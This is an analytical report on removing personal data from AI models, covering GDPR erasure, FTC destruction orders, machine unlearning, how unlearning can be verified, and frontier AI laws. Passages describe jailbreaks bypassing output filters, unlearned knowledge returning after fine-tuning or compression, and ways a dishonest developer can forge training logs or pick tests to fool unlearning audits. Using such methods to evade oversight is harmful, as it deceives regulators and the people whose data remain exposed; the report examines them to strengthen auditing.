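The argument for requiring erasure from the model too is that Article 17 covers personal data in any form and some models contain personal data, so a company that deletes only the stored record has left some of the data in place. Kris Shrishak, in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, an expert report that the EDPB published in January 2025, states that erasure involves deleting both the training data and their influence on the model. He considers retraining without the data effective but very expensive for large models. These views are his, not the Board's, and he submitted the report nine months before the Board adopted its opinion.

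The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) came close to the same position in December 2024. Its *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* told organisations that they need a way to act on people's rights requests in both the training data and, if it contains personal data, the trained model. It warned that without effective tools, their processing may be unlawful. Developers who answered the ICO's consultation had argued that retraining was impractical or not technically feasible. Civil society groups said that a model whose developer can't honour people's rights is unlawful, and that "untested and unproven methods are not acceptable". The ICO complained that industry had given it no "clear and verifiable evidence" about practical measures.

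CNIL starts from the same premise but asks less of companies. Its January 2026 guidance extends people's rights to any model that is not anonymous, a category that CNIL says generally includes large language models trained on public sources. Whether a company must alter the model depends on how sensitive the data are and how much harm their disclosure would cause, weighed against the feasibility and cost of the remedy. The sensitivity of Clara's health data would count strongly in her favour. A model's false statement that someone had committed a crime or died would also be a strong reason to require a remedy, and CNIL gives both as examples of harm.

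The French approach also lets a developer wait and handle many requests together at a periodic retraining, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. The developer must then provide the updated model to its users. Clara's data would stay in the model until the next scheduled version. CNIL recommends that companies tell people whether they have applied a request to the training data, the model or both, which would prevent much of the confusion over the word "deleted".

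Under this approach, if the company can't tell whether the model has stored anything about Clara, it may ask her for prompts that reveal her data. Article 11 of the GDPR relieves companies of some duties when they can't identify a person, and CNIL accepts that this can apply to models. The ICO warns companies not to use the article to avoid their obligations. Someone who has never used the model, or doesn't know which of her old posts the company collected, may struggle to find the right prompts.

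### What companies usually do

When someone requests erasure, privacy teams usually delete the source data everywhere they are stored and exclude the person from future training, but do not retrain models that have already learned from the data. *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, by Divija Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, defends this practice. The International Association of Privacy Professionals published the article in June 2026. Kota calls the practice the most honest answer available, arguing that a company can guarantee the exclusion and auditors can check it, whereas machine unlearning is not yet reliable or verifiable enough. Kota acknowledges that the position "has not been tested in enforcement".

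The defence applies only if the training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and an evaluation has already shown that the model does not memorise or leak data. If any of these conditions fails, Kota accepts that retraining may be necessary. Kota therefore disagrees with the ICO less than the article's title suggests. A model that passed a sufficiently demanding evaluation might be anonymous under the EDPB's test, in which case Article 17 would not apply to it. If the evaluation was weak, the practice has little support.

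Kota also argues that one person's influence is "already diluted across billions of parameters". This is less persuasive, because the EDPB asks whether anyone can get the data out, and a model may still be able to reproduce Clara's post despite that dilution. The argument is stronger for models trained with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can contribute. Shrishak notes that even then the contribution is not zero, and many deletion requests together can have a real effect. He describes a policy under which the company retires and retrains the model once enough requests have accumulated. A company that judges each request separately may never reach that threshold.

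The usual practice is evidence only that the company erased the record and will not train on it again. To show anything about the existing model, the company needs evaluation results, preferably including a test with the requester's own data.

### Filtering instead of deleting

Many companies offer a filter instead of changing the model. The model generates an answer as before, and a separate program checks the prompt, the answer or both before the user sees anything. If the program finds a blocked name or what looks like private information, it withholds or rewrites the answer. A user who asks about Clara by name might now get a refusal.

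The filter leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so whatever the model memorised about Clara is still there. A user might avoid the filter by describing her without naming her, or by using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat it. Privacy International's *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI* calls filters "inherently unreliable" because they can't cover every use. If the developer has released the parameters, anyone can run the model without the filter. Francis and colleagues also point out that to keep suppressing a person's information, the company has to retain some of it so that the filter can screen for it.

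Regulators disagree about whether filters are enough. The ICO says they may not be sufficient, because they "do not actually remove the data from the model". CNIL accepts robust filters where retraining would be disproportionate, though it describes the available remedies as "either particularly expensive and delicate or imperfect". PPC Land reports that CNIL prefers general rules against generating personal data over blacklists of names. With a general rule, the company also wouldn't need to keep a list of people who asked for their data to be erased.

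A company that trains on personal data without consent often relies on its "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. The EDPB's opinion also lists output filters among the extra safeguards that can help tip this balance in the company's favour. The Board warns against confusing such safeguards with measures that the GDPR requires anyway. A company that cites the opinion to show that its filter satisfies an erasure request is therefore relying on a passage about whether it may process the data at all.

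CNIL has also proposed placing robust filters around a model to prevent any processing of personal data. This is harder to reconcile with the Board's test of anonymity, which includes the means that the company itself is reasonably likely to use. A company can switch off its own filter, though it might answer that it is not reasonably likely to do so. That answer would not help if the model's parameters were public.

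### California's AB 1008

California has come closer than the European authorities to accepting filters in general. AB 1008, which the governor signed in September 2024, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to state that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The amendment took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*.

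Staff at the state's privacy agency thought the bill only restated existing law. In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2024) advised the agency's board that personal information in an AI system is still personal information, so businesses must respond to requests to delete it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (2024) and its allies called the new wording "inaccurate and misleading" and objected that the bill did not define "AI systems".

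The missing definition matters because an earlier draft referred to "the model weights of artificial neural networks", meaning the parameters themselves, while the final text refers to systems, which can include the filters and interfaces around a model. Francis and colleagues report that a legislative analysis from August 2024 suggested four ways to comply with a deletion request: filter the system's inputs and outputs, exclude the person from the training data, fine-tune the model so that it stops producing the information, or alter its parameters directly. On that reading, a filter alone could be enough to comply.

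A company could also argue from the phrase "capable of outputting" that a filtered system has lost the capability. But a system that refuses ordinary users and still answers anyone who uses a well-known jailbreak is, in practice, capable of the output. The state's attorney general and privacy agency have to settle the question, and a company that relies on a filter should at least have to disclose which attempts to bypass it have failed. The law might not help Clara anyway, because California's definition of personal information excludes much that is publicly available.

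### Orders to destroy the model

In several settlements, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to destroy models built with wrongly obtained data.

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo app called Ever, deceived users about its use of facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-management app to children as young as eight, and the FTC alleged that they collected the children's data without proper notice to parents or parental consent. The FTC also alleged that the way the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in its shops was unfair to customers. The terms below come from the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* for Everalbum, its *Decision and Order* for Rite Aid, and a law firm's account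 of the WW settlement, *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* (2022).

| Company | Data to destroy | Deadline for models and algorithms | Proof of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Photos and videos from deactivated accounts, within 30 days; numerical descriptions of faces made without express consent, within 90 days | 90 days | Sworn statements; a sworn compliance report after one year |
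| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Data collected through the programme without parental notice and consent, within 30 days | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Photos and videos used or collected for facial recognition, within 45 days | 45 days | Sworn statement; any confirmations from third parties |

All three orders covered models developed or derived "in whole or in part" from the data. The FTC had to show only that the company had used the data to build the model, not that the model had memorised anyone's face or weight. The FTC can usually establish this from the company's own records, whereas the EDPB's test of anonymity depends on what remains in the model, which takes difficult technical tests to establish. The drawback of the FTC's approach is that a company may have to destroy a model that no longer reveals anything about anyone.

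The Rite Aid order also gave the company 60 days to identify the third parties, other than government bodies, that had received the images or anything derived from them. The company had to instruct them to delete the material, demand written confirmation, and send each reply to the FTC within ten days of receiving it. If a company has shared a model widely, its own sworn statement is weak evidence that the copies have been deleted.

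None of the provisions on destruction required an independent inspection. The FTC relied mainly on statements made under penalty of perjury, although it could also demand Everalbum's records and interview its staff. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that the FTC promised to publish Everalbum's one-year report after the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, asked it to. Sworn statements are reasonable evidence of destruction, because the people who deleted a file know that they did so and risk prosecution if they lie. They are much weaker evidence that a surviving model no longer retains something it learned, because an engineer could swear to that in good faith and be wrong if the test used to check it was unreliable.

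These orders are limited precedents for a request like Clara's. They came from settlements in which Everalbum and Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations. They also punished companies for how they had obtained or used many people's data. A facial recognition model or a diet app's algorithm is also likely to cost far less to replace than a large language model. European authorities can also order a model destroyed, but they must consider whether that is proportionate, and one person's forum posts would rarely justify it.

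## Can machine unlearning be relied on, and can anyone check it?

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of some data from a model without destroying the model. A company can do this exactly for small models designed for the purpose. For large language models, most available methods only make certain answers less likely, and the knowledge often returns after further training. Outsiders also find it hard to check a company's claim that it has removed the data's influence, because a model's parameters contain no list of the data that produced them.

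### Exact unlearning

The simplest exact method is to retrain the model from scratch without the data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA, which reduces the retraining needed by limiting in advance how far any record's influence can spread. SISA divides the training data into shards, for example 20, and puts each record in only one. The company trains a model on each shard and combines the predictions, in the simplest case by majority vote. To remove a record, the company deletes it and retrains only the model whose shard contained it, on a twentieth of the data.

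Slicing saves more time but takes more storage. The company feeds each shard to its model in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice. If the record was in slice 30 of 50, retraining can start from the copy saved before slice 30.

The savings shrink as requests accumulate. If n requests arrive together and are spread randomly across the 20 shards, they affect 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) shards on average. Eight requests affect about 7 shards, 39 affect about 17, and 60, or three per shard, affect about 19. Bourtoule and colleagues find that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three requests per shard. They measured the following results with 20 shards of 50 slices each.

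| Dataset | Requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 percentage points |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet (photographs of many kinds of object) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

Accuracy fell so far on ImageNet because the task is hard and each model was trained on only a twentieth of the images. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the drop to about 2 percentage points by starting from models already trained on other images.

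That remedy is little use for a large language model. Most of the personal data enters during the initial training on web text, so a company can't treat that stage as a safe starting point. If it sharded the web text instead, each model would train on far less text, and the company would have to run all 20 models to produce every token. A popular chatbot could also receive 60 deletion requests very quickly. And one person's data may be spread across many shards. If Clara, the forum user with epilepsy, wrote 30 posts and the company assigned them to shards at random, they would reach about 16 of the 20. Grouping posts by author would keep hers together, but other users' quotes of her could still end up in other shards.

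According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA's exact guarantee covers only deletion requests that do not depend on the models the company has released. Clara may well ask for deletion because a chatbot has just revealed her illness, and the guarantee would not cover that request. The paper proposes fixing this by selecting the shards independently of one another, so a regulator should ask any company that claims exact unlearning how it selected its shards.

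### Approximate unlearning and its standard

With approximate unlearning, the company adjusts the model's existing parameters instead of retraining it. One early method stores how each batch of data changed the parameters, then subtracts the changes from batches that contained the deleted record. The record's indirect effects remain, because every later training step started from parameters it had already altered. For language models, the best-known approach is gradient ascent, which *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes as training in reverse. It makes the text to be forgotten less probable, where ordinary training would make it more probable. Too much gradient ascent makes the model worse at other tasks.

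To judge whether the result is close enough to a retrained model, researchers borrowed a standard from differential privacy. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state it as two inequalities, which in slightly simpler notation are:

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. U is the model produced by unlearning, and R is the model that retraining without the data to be removed would produce. S is any set of possible models, such as all those that would complete Clara's post from its first line, and Pr[U ∈ S] is the probability that U is in that set. e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between Pr[U ∈ S] and Pr[R ∈ S], and delta (δ) allows a small additional difference. The inequalities must hold for every S. If ε and δ are both zero, U and R have the same probability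 distribution and the unlearning is exact.

Suppose that 1% of retrained models would still complete Clara's post, perhaps because another user had quoted it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, at most 1.2% of unlearned models may do so. With ε = 3 the limit rises to about 20%, and with ε = 5 it exceeds 100%, so it rules out nothing. A regulator therefore learns almost nothing from a company's claim to meet the standard unless the company states its ε and δ.

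The second inequality guards against forgetting too much. If half of retrained models would give an ordinary answer to some question about Clara, and no unlearned model would, the inequality fails unless δ is at least 0.5. The inequality protects Clara as well as the model, because a conspicuous gap in the model's answers suggests that it was once trained on her data. Marino and colleagues note that researchers call this the "Streisand Effect".

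Some approximate methods come with a proof that they meet such a standard. Bogen and colleagues caution that the proofs depend on theoretical assumptions, and that nearly all of them concern classification models, not text generators. For large language models, the standard therefore defines success, but a company usually can't show that it has met the standard.

### Removing and suppressing

Bogen and colleagues explain that the two kinds of "unlearning", removal and suppression, have different targets. Removal works on specific items in the training data, such as one scientific paper on designing new viruses. It can't target the general knowledge of how to make a toxic molecule, which the model may have pieced together from thousands of harmless documents. Suppression can aim at such general knowledge but doesn't remove it.

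This is why technical methods often don't match legal duties. An erasure request concerns particular data and may have nothing to do with what the model says to users. Retraining may not satisfy a duty to prevent dangerous or infringing outputs, as with the Spiderman lookalikes. Suppressing outputs has limits too, because the harm can depend on what someone does with an innocent-looking answer. Bogen and colleagues compare generative models to personal computers, which people can use to commit fraud or to write a musical. They doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full compliance, though they expect it to help in limited ways.

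A method's stated purpose doesn't reliably show whether it removes knowledge from a model or suppresses it. Ren and colleagues sort methods by which of the two their designers intended, then review evidence that many of the removal methods, including gradient ascent, may work like suppression in practice.

Yoon and colleagues propose reserving the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of precisely specified data, judged by comparison with a model retrained without that data. They would give other names to training a model to refuse, overwriting a fact, scrambling the model's internal processing of a topic, or filtering its answers. They worry that a company can do well on a benchmark for one aim and present the score as evidence that it has achieved another. They examine four benchmarks that researchers commonly use.

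| Benchmark | What a good score shows | Does it compare the model with a retrained one? |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | The probabilities that the model gives to right and wrong answers resemble a retrained model's | Yes, but some later studies leave the comparison out |
| MUSE | The model reveals less of the text, the facts and who was in the data | For the privacy test; the scores for text and facts simply reward low overlap |
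| RWKU | Facts about the real world stay hidden under many kinds of questioning | No |
| WMDP | The model answers fewer questions correctly on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | No |

A model that refuses every question can score very well on a test that rewards low overlap with the forgotten text. A model retrained without that text would often score worse, because it would still try to answer and would get part of the answer right.

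The comparison with a retrained model matters most when the data taught a general skill. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer that trained a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning generated by a competitor's model. The developer could easily stop its model from answering the questions in that dataset. But if the model is still better at mathematics than it would have been without the data, the data's influence remains. Testing only the original questions would miss this, so the researchers recommend testing new problems as well.

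One objection is that keeping the information from users is often enough. Yoon and colleagues agree where exposure is the only concern. Another objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model just for comparison. They reply that a company can use a substitute, such as the last version saved before the data entered training, provided it explains what the substitute can't show. They would also tolerate "unlearning" as an umbrella term if writers always specified which kind they meant. A regulator doesn't need to take a side on vocabulary, but should ask which model the company used as the comparison for any unlearning score.

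### Does the knowledge come back?

Unlearned knowledge often returns with further training. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods tested could prevent a model from relearning hazardous biochemical knowledge. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) gives figures for one popular method, negative preference optimisation, on WMDP's biology questions. After unlearning, the model answered 26% correctly, about the same as guessing among four options. After a little further training, the score rose to 51%, and in another test to 63%. Adding a new protective technique reduced these scores to 26% and 36%. This is a large improvement, but it was shown on only one 7-billion-parameter model and against one kind of attack.

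Knowledge can also return without an attacker. Companies routinely compress models by storing each parameter in fewer bits, so that they run on cheaper hardware. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) finds that existing unlearning methods fail when models are compressed to four bits per parameter, and warns policymakers who might rely on unlearning for safety certification. An authority should therefore test the version of the model that people use, not only the version the company evaluated.

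If an unlearned model relearns a subject through further training, that does not by itself show that removal was incomplete, because the training would teach something even to a model that had never encountered the subject. It shows this only if the unlearned model recovers the knowledge more easily than a model retrained without the data would learn it. Recovery after compression is stronger evidence, because compression adds no information, so any answers that return must still have been in the model's parameters.

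### Why the parameters can't prove it

Suppose a company tells a regulator that it has unlearned Clara's posts, and hands over the model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show why the regulator can't confirm this from the parameters. At each step of training, the program takes a batch of records, calculates how each one would change the parameters, and applies the average change. Different batches can have the same average, just as 2, 4 and 9 have the same average as 3, 5 and 7. A batch with Clara's posts and a batch without them can therefore change the parameters in practically the same way. If the company could find a substitute for every batch that contained her posts, it could reach the same final parameters without her data.

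Thudi and colleagues proved that such substitutes exist when batches are large enough and the company can draw on unlimited data. They also found close substitutes in practice for a small model that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the substitute steps ended about 10⁻⁶ away from the real ones. If unlearning is defined only by a model's parameters, a company could leave its model unchanged and declare the unlearning complete.

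The company could instead supply a log of its training, with the batch it used at each step and the parameters that resulted, and an inspector could rerun some of the steps to check it. But the company might take the log of the original training and replace only the batches that contained Clara's post. The inspector has to tolerate small discrepancies, because different hardware rounds numbers differently, so a substitute batch that produced nearly the same parameters would pass.

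*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how a dishonest company can defeat both common kinds of check. In a backdoor check, people plant altered records in the training data, ask the company to remove them, and test whether the model still reacts to the alterations. In a reproducing check, an inspector reruns the logged retraining. The company in the paper retrains without the deleted records, but at each step it picks the remaining records that best imitate them. Its log is accurate and it passes both checks, even though the new model still preserves information from the deleted data.

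Clara couldn't have used a backdoor check anyway, because she would have had to plant the altered records before the company collected her posts. She also can't get a log unless the company kept one and agrees to share it.

Even an honest company has to choose which tests to report. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, describes research in which the same model passes one test of unlearning and fails another. A company could run several tests and publish only the ones its model passed, so the regulator should choose the tests or at least see all the results.

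### Auditing the procedure instead

Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company's only auditable claim about unlearning is that it used a particular procedure designed for outside scrutiny. An auditor would check how the company made the model instead of searching the finished model for traces of the removed data.

Later research makes such checks look more promising than the early results suggested. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found that known methods of faking a training step often leave discrepancies several orders of magnitude larger than those from honestly rerunning it. An inspector who tolerates only the normal amount of noise would catch these fakes. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove for simple models, and under extra assumptions for more complex ones, that very few possible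 records could stand in for a deleted one. A forger would probably have to use unusual data, which statistical tests could detect.

These replies work best against a company that doctors an old log. The check by Suliman and colleagues wouldn't catch the company that Zhang and colleagues describe, because that company really did retrain its model, and an auditor can rerun the retraining without unusual error. To catch it, the auditor would have to test whether the batches look randomly chosen. It would be safer for the auditor to set the order of the data, for example by supplying the random seed after the company has committed to a dataset.

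Cryptography could reduce how much the company has to reveal. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it carried out a computation correctly without disclosing the underlying data. The system includes defences against two published ways of faking the record. Checking the training of a large model would probably cost an ordinary user too much, so Thudi and colleagues suggest that a regulator could bear the cost on users' behalf.

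An audit can confirm which unlearning procedure a company ran, but how much that proves depends on the procedure. If the company retrained without Clara's posts, a sound audit is strong evidence that those posts no longer influence the model. Confirming that it used gradient ascent is weaker evidence, because gradient ascent may only have suppressed the information. The auditor also has to confirm that the company found every copy of the posts, and that the model in the log is the one it now offers to the public.

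Unlearning could also be defined in a way that an outsider can test. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions that depend on a retrained model "generally not auditable". It proposes testing instead whether the model's outputs are statistically independent of the information to be forgotten. If the model also remains useful enough, passing this test implies a form of approximate unlearning. An inspector could run the test without training a second model.

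### Leaving the data out from the start

A company can avoid many of these problems by never training on the data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with harmless proxy questions. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Their filter searched each document for terms on a list. In one version, a small classifier then decided which documents with two or more of those terms to discard. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

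The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects, and they still resisted learning the missing material after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of it. Safeguards added after training have generally failed within several hundred steps. The experiment also provides a baseline that relearning tests often lack, by showing that a model that has never seen the material takes a long time to learn it. If an unlearned model recovers the knowledge quickly, much of it was probably still there.

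Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. Models can learn from small fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model did about as well on medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Filtering was also ten times more robust to hostile further training than a leading unlearning method, and its advantage grew with the size of the model. They could still train the filtered models to refuse medical questions, although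 a common worry had been that filtering would prevent this.

Filtering depends on identifying the material to remove, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes good labels as hard to get at scale. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still work if the developer discards more text and has enough computing power for training. Their results also show a weaker effect if filtering starts late, as *DETER* (2026) notes, so evidence of filtering should cover the whole of training.

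The larger weakness is that a filter only controls what a model learns in training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, as a search tool might do. No defence they tried withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. Many current products search the web, so filtering the model's training data doesn't make the whole system safe. Both experiments also used proxies for dangerous knowledge, and tested models much smaller than today's leading ones.

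Filtering has a practical advantage over unlearning as evidence, because an inspector can examine the filter and samples of what it discarded and kept, and can then test the model. But the developer has to know before training what to leave out, which is possible for a category such as dangerous virology. Clara's request arrives after the model has learned from her posts, so a filter can protect her only in the next version.

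### Which duties can unlearning support?

Marino and colleagues list six ways unlearning might help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The duties in the table come from their list, and the assessments draw on the results above.

| Purpose under the AI Act | What the company would have to show | Can unlearning support it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Improving accuracy | The system is accurate enough for its use | Yes, if an ordinary accuracy test confirms it |
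| Reducing bias | Differences in treatment or error between groups have fallen to an acceptable level | Yes, if the company measures each group again |
| Undoing data poisoning | The behaviour that an attacker planted has gone | Only if tests of that behaviour confirm it |
| Resisting attacks on confidentiality | Attackers can't extract private data from the model | Not on its own |
| Reducing harmful outputs | The remaining risk is acceptable | As one layer among several, and not where users can retrain the model |
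| Complying with copyright law | The company respects the choices of rights holders | Rarely for works already in a large model |

Unlearning is most useful where the law requires a result that anyone can measure, such as accuracy. Bias can also be measured, but an improvement for one group can come with a loss for another, so a single average isn't enough.

In experiments cited by Yoon and colleagues, existing unlearning methods often failed to remove behaviour planted by data poisoning, across several types of attack and model. A developer may still try unlearning, since the aim is to cancel the effect of specific records, but the evidence has to be a test of the behaviour, not a report that the poisoned records are gone.

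Unlearning can even harm confidentiality. Marino and colleagues warn that removing some records can expose information about the people whose data remain. A company that offers unlearning as protection against attacks that extract personal information should therefore test the privacy of those people as well as that of the person who requested removal.

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy that respects rights holders who opt out of data mining. A company can reliably honour an opt-out by excluding the works before training. If it has already trained on them, unlearning may stop the model from reciting passages, but the company can't use it to show that the works no longer influence the model. Marino and colleagues take a similar view of the Act's rules on training data quality for high-risk systems. They read those rules as applying to the dataset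 itself, so unlearning afterwards can't cure a breach.

Their list leaves out the right to erasure under data protection law. A company with a small model and sharded data can erase data exactly and prove it with an audited log. The developer of a large language model can usually show only that it has deleted Clara's posts, that the current model no longer repeats them under specified tests, and that the developer will not train the next version on them. If the law requires that the current model retain nothing from her posts, no approximate method available today can prove compliance.

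## How do frontier AI laws and voluntary pledges treat unproven safeguards?

Frontier AI laws apply to the most capable and expensive models. The US laws require developers to publish and follow a plan for managing severe risks, but they don't specify how well any safeguard in the plan must work. Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, and restricting who can use it. The EU's code for general-purpose models goes further by requiring companies that sign it to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though the companies write the criteria themselves.

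### The White House pledges

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect their models' parameters from theft, and to develop "robust" provenance or watermarking systems for audio and images. The watermarking pledge didn't cover text or define "robust". PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that some pledges called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies.

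Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

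The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Companies did best on watermarking and provenance, with an average of 92%, but half of them, including Anthropic, made no audio or image models and received full marks by default. The other eight averaged 84%.

Even for those eight, a point for a "robust" watermark required no test of robustness. Amazon received the point for stating that every image and video from its Nova models carries a watermark. The score therefore shows only that companies say they have installed watermarks.

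Scores were much lower for red-teaming (35%) and for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses (34%). Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming that covered all the risks in the pledge. For protecting model parameters, the paper gives an average of 17% in one place and 23% in another, because its text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero while its tables give Palantir full marks.

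A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its pledges, because only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Some of the scoring was generous. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child exploitation. The study also can't show whether the pledges changed what companies did, because it didn't measure their practices beforehand.

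Wang and colleagues attribute many of these difficulties to how the pledges were drafted. The pledges did not specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and nobody was assigned to monitor them. The researchers recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company has met it.

The companies said they intended to keep the pledges until regulations on the same issues came into force. The next administration rescinded the executive order that followed the pledges, but nobody formally withdrew them. Legislators have since made parts of the pledges compulsory. The marking laws in the EU and California now cover much of the watermarking pledge, and several newer laws cover safety testing and reporting.

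### The EU code for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to do so. The code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Providers may show compliance by other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

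A company that signs must write a framework that defines risk tiers, justifies which risks it would accept, and outlines the safeguards it would need at each tier. Before releasing a model, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. Under Measure 4.2, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises, the company's decisions to develop, release or use a model depend on whether it judges the risks acceptable.

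If a company would consider a model too dangerous without a filter, it needs grounds for believing that the filter reduces the risk enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) describes Measure 5.1 as also requiring safeguards that keep the risk acceptable throughout the model's life.

This makes the code stricter about immature techniques than the marking duty in Article 50(2), which applies only as far as technically feasible. Signatories to the code also accept that they will often have to match or exceed the state of the art. But if the best available safeguard leaves the risk unacceptable, a company can't cite the state of the art to justify releasing the model.

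The obvious weakness is that the company writes its own definition of "acceptable". But it must justify the definition and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. The European Commission's code also requires the company to reassess the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. One listed reason is that safeguards have become, or are likely to become, "materially less effective". A newly published attack on a similar company's filter seems to qualify, even if nobody has yet used it against the company's own model.

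### California, New York and Illinois

The three American state laws share the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The laws concern catastrophic risks, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon and so materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident.

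California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported sufficiently and consistently. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the developer applies safeguards, reviews their adequacy before releasing a model, and uses third parties to assess their effectiveness. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for any of these. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

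A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives its promises a legal force that the White House pledges lacked, but it also discourages precise promises. A developer that promises to block 99% of dangerous requests is in breach if its filter blocks 97%, while it is much harder to show that a developer with a worse filter has broken a promise of "appropriate safeguards". A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

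SB 53 gives California's attorney general another way to challenge a claim about a safeguard, because it bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". This exception could decide a case about an immature technique, because engineers may sincerely believe that a filter works when they have barely tested it. Whether that belief was reasonable should depend on the tests they had run, so the attorney general should ask to see those tests.

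The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill called its approach "very light-touch", in contrast to SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The lighter approach is practical because legislators who don't know which safeguards work can still make developers disclose what they are doing, and can use the disclosures to write better rules later. The risk is that readers mistake a published framework for proof that its safeguards work.

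New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The state will enforce the act from January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The difference that matters for safeguards is that the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, so New York has a stronger basis for rejecting a vague one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

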